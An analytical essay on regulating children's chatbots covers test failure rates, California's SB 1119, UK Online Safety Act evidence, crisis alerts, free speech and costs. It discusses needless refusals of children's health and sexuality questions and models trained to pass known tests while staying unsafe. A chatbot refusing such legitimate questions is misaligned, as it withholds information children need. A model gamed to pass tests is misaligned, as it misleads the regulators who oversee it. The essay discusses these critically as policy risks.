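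Setting a maximum failure rate involves choosing who bears the risk of error. If a chatbot gets through 3,000 difficult test conversations without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 1 in 1,000. But a chatbot that fails only 1 time in 10,000 would still have a 26% chance of failing this test. Allowing one failure would be fairer to careful developers, because that chance would drop to about 4%, but it would protect children less, because a pass would then show only that the rate was below about 1 in 630.

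The regulator must also decide whether to set a stricter limit for companies with more users, because more children would get hurt, or the same limit for every company, because each child faces the same risk.

The limit on refusals stops a developer from passing the test by making the chatbot avoid every awkward subject. Whoever writes the list of test questions therefore decides what a primary school child may learn from the chatbot. Some parents would object to including questions about same-sex parents, and others to leaving them out.

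Retesting an updated chatbot with 300 conversations instead of the full 3,000 is faster but more likely to miss a rise in failures. If an update raised the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, there would be a 74% chance that 300 conversations contained no failure. Running all 3,000 again would produce at least one failure about 95% of the time, but would also delay updates that fix faults.

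Too few of the test conversations are long. Only 300 of the difficult ones last 200 turns, so finding no failures among them would show only that fewer than 1 in 100 such conversations go wrong. A regulator more worried about lonely children than about typical pupils would run more of these long conversations.

### Do duties on systems work?

There is little direct evidence on whether this approach works for chatbots, since California's main duties haven't started and Australia has only just passed its law. The UK's experience with social media gives some reason for doubt. At a House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee hearing on 3 November 2026, the chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties to protect children took effect.

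Sir Jeremy Wright replied that online harms keep multiplying, so steady exposure might mean that companies are keeping pace. He was the minister responsible when the government published its 2019 white paper, and he admitted to feeling parental responsibility for the Act. His explanation is possible, but it could excuse almost any result. Testing it would require a comparison, such as between services that changed their systems and similar ones that did not.

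Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped develop the idea behind the Act, told the committee that the codes took time to arrive and enforcement has barely begun. This is a better reason not to call the duties a failure yet, because nine months is a short time for companies to redesign their products and for Ofcom to penalise those that don't.

The Ofcom finding is also weak evidence about standalone chatbots, because the duties did not apply to them. A social network has to deal with material that millions of strangers post, whereas a chatbot's developer controls the model, the instructions and the filters. The changes in ChatGPT's answers about depression showed that what a chatbot tells teenagers can improve or worsen within weeks. It is uncertain whether a legal duty would make developers use their control well.

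The evidence from social media regulation is not very encouraging. Woods observed that Ofcom's codes concentrate on what the Act specifically mentions, such as take-down systems and age checks, and said she had expected the regulator to go further without explicit instructions. In the EU, the Commission's provisional findings against Meta describe a risk of scam advertisements that hardly changed over four annual risk reports, so a company can evidently assess a risk every year without reducing it much.

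These examples favour writing some specific requirements into the law. Wright argued that a list of dos and don'ts goes out of date almost immediately. He has a point about new harms, since nobody drafting a list in 2019 would have included a chatbot that flirts with children. But a law can combine a list with a general duty, as SB 1119 does. The operator must still assess risks that the fourteen listed behaviours don't cover, and prosecutors don't have to argue from first principles that a chatbot shouldn't express romantic interest in a child.

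### Private conversations and needless refusals

Filters and crisis alerts require software to read children's private conversations. In a messaging app, this software would monitor a conversation between two people. A chatbot already processes every word to reply, so a filter that blocks a bad answer and keeps no record adds little intrusion. The intrusion grows when the company stores what the filter found, shows it to staff or tells a parent.

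When a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, SB 1119 will require the operator either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this could put the child in serious danger, or to give the child a direct route to a crisis helpline. This is more flexible than Lecher's account, which says operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Once an operator knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must tell a parent if practicable. It must also keep the relevant records for at least three years.

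The choice between alerting parents and showing a helpline matters because many alerts will be false when real emergencies are rare. A child who sees an unnecessary helpline button loses almost nothing. A false alert could reveal to parents something their child had told nobody else, and the child might stop asking for help. So it would make sense to offer the helpline on fairly weak evidence and alert parents only on stronger evidence.

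Filters can also block information that children need. SB 1119 protects age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, but it has no similar clause for health or sexuality. It also requires operators to prevent most chatbots from "attempting to diagnose or treat" a child. A cautious developer might therefore make its chatbot refuse questions about period pain, or about whether it is normal for a boy to like boys. There is not yet good evidence of how often this happens. Regulators could measure it by testing for needless refusals as well as harmful answers, but the Californian law does not require tests for needless refusals.

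### Free speech in US courts

American companies may argue that these laws violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. Courts have not settled how far the amendment protects what a chatbot writes. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case brought by Sewell Setzer's mother, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The judge also let product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed.

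That distinction favours regulating systems, but the ruling does not bind other courts, and requiring companies to assess risks can also raise free-speech problems. In August 2024, a federal appeals court found that an earlier California law probably violated the First Amendment by making companies report on the risk that children would encounter harmful content on their services. The state can argue that SB 1119 is different because it concerns how a company's own product behaves and covers physical harm. The ban on flattery looks more vulnerable because it depends directly on what the chatbot says, while the limits on notifications are probably safer. If a court strikes down one part of the law, the rest can remain in force.

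### Coaching and cost

Developers can train a model to pass a known test without making it much safer. SB 1119 addresses this only indirectly, by requiring an operator that relied solely on public benchmarks to justify that decision. A regulator could do more by keeping half of the test prompts secret. If a chatbot failed in 1 in 1,000 conversations based on the published prompts but 1 in 50 based on equally difficult secret ones, the developer probably trained it for the test.

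Small companies will find testing harder to afford. American Innovators Network told legislators that SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to a California Assembly analysis. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032, but not from risk assessments. OpenAI supported the law, and an Assembly analysis of a parallel bill traces the framework to a ballot initiative by OpenAI and Common Sense Media. A large company has less to fear from compliance costs than a small competitor does, though that doesn't make the law bad.

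Under the draft standard for the homework chatbot, a full test would involve about 171,000 replies. Software could generate and screen them fairly cheaply, so most of the cost would probably be for human markers. If two people each marked 500 conversations, at ten minutes per conversation and £40 an hour, the marking would cost about £6,700. A three-person company could afford that once a year, but not after every small change to its instructions. The company that supplies the model could share the cost by testing the model once and publishing the results. The three developers would then mainly test the effects of their own instructions and filter.
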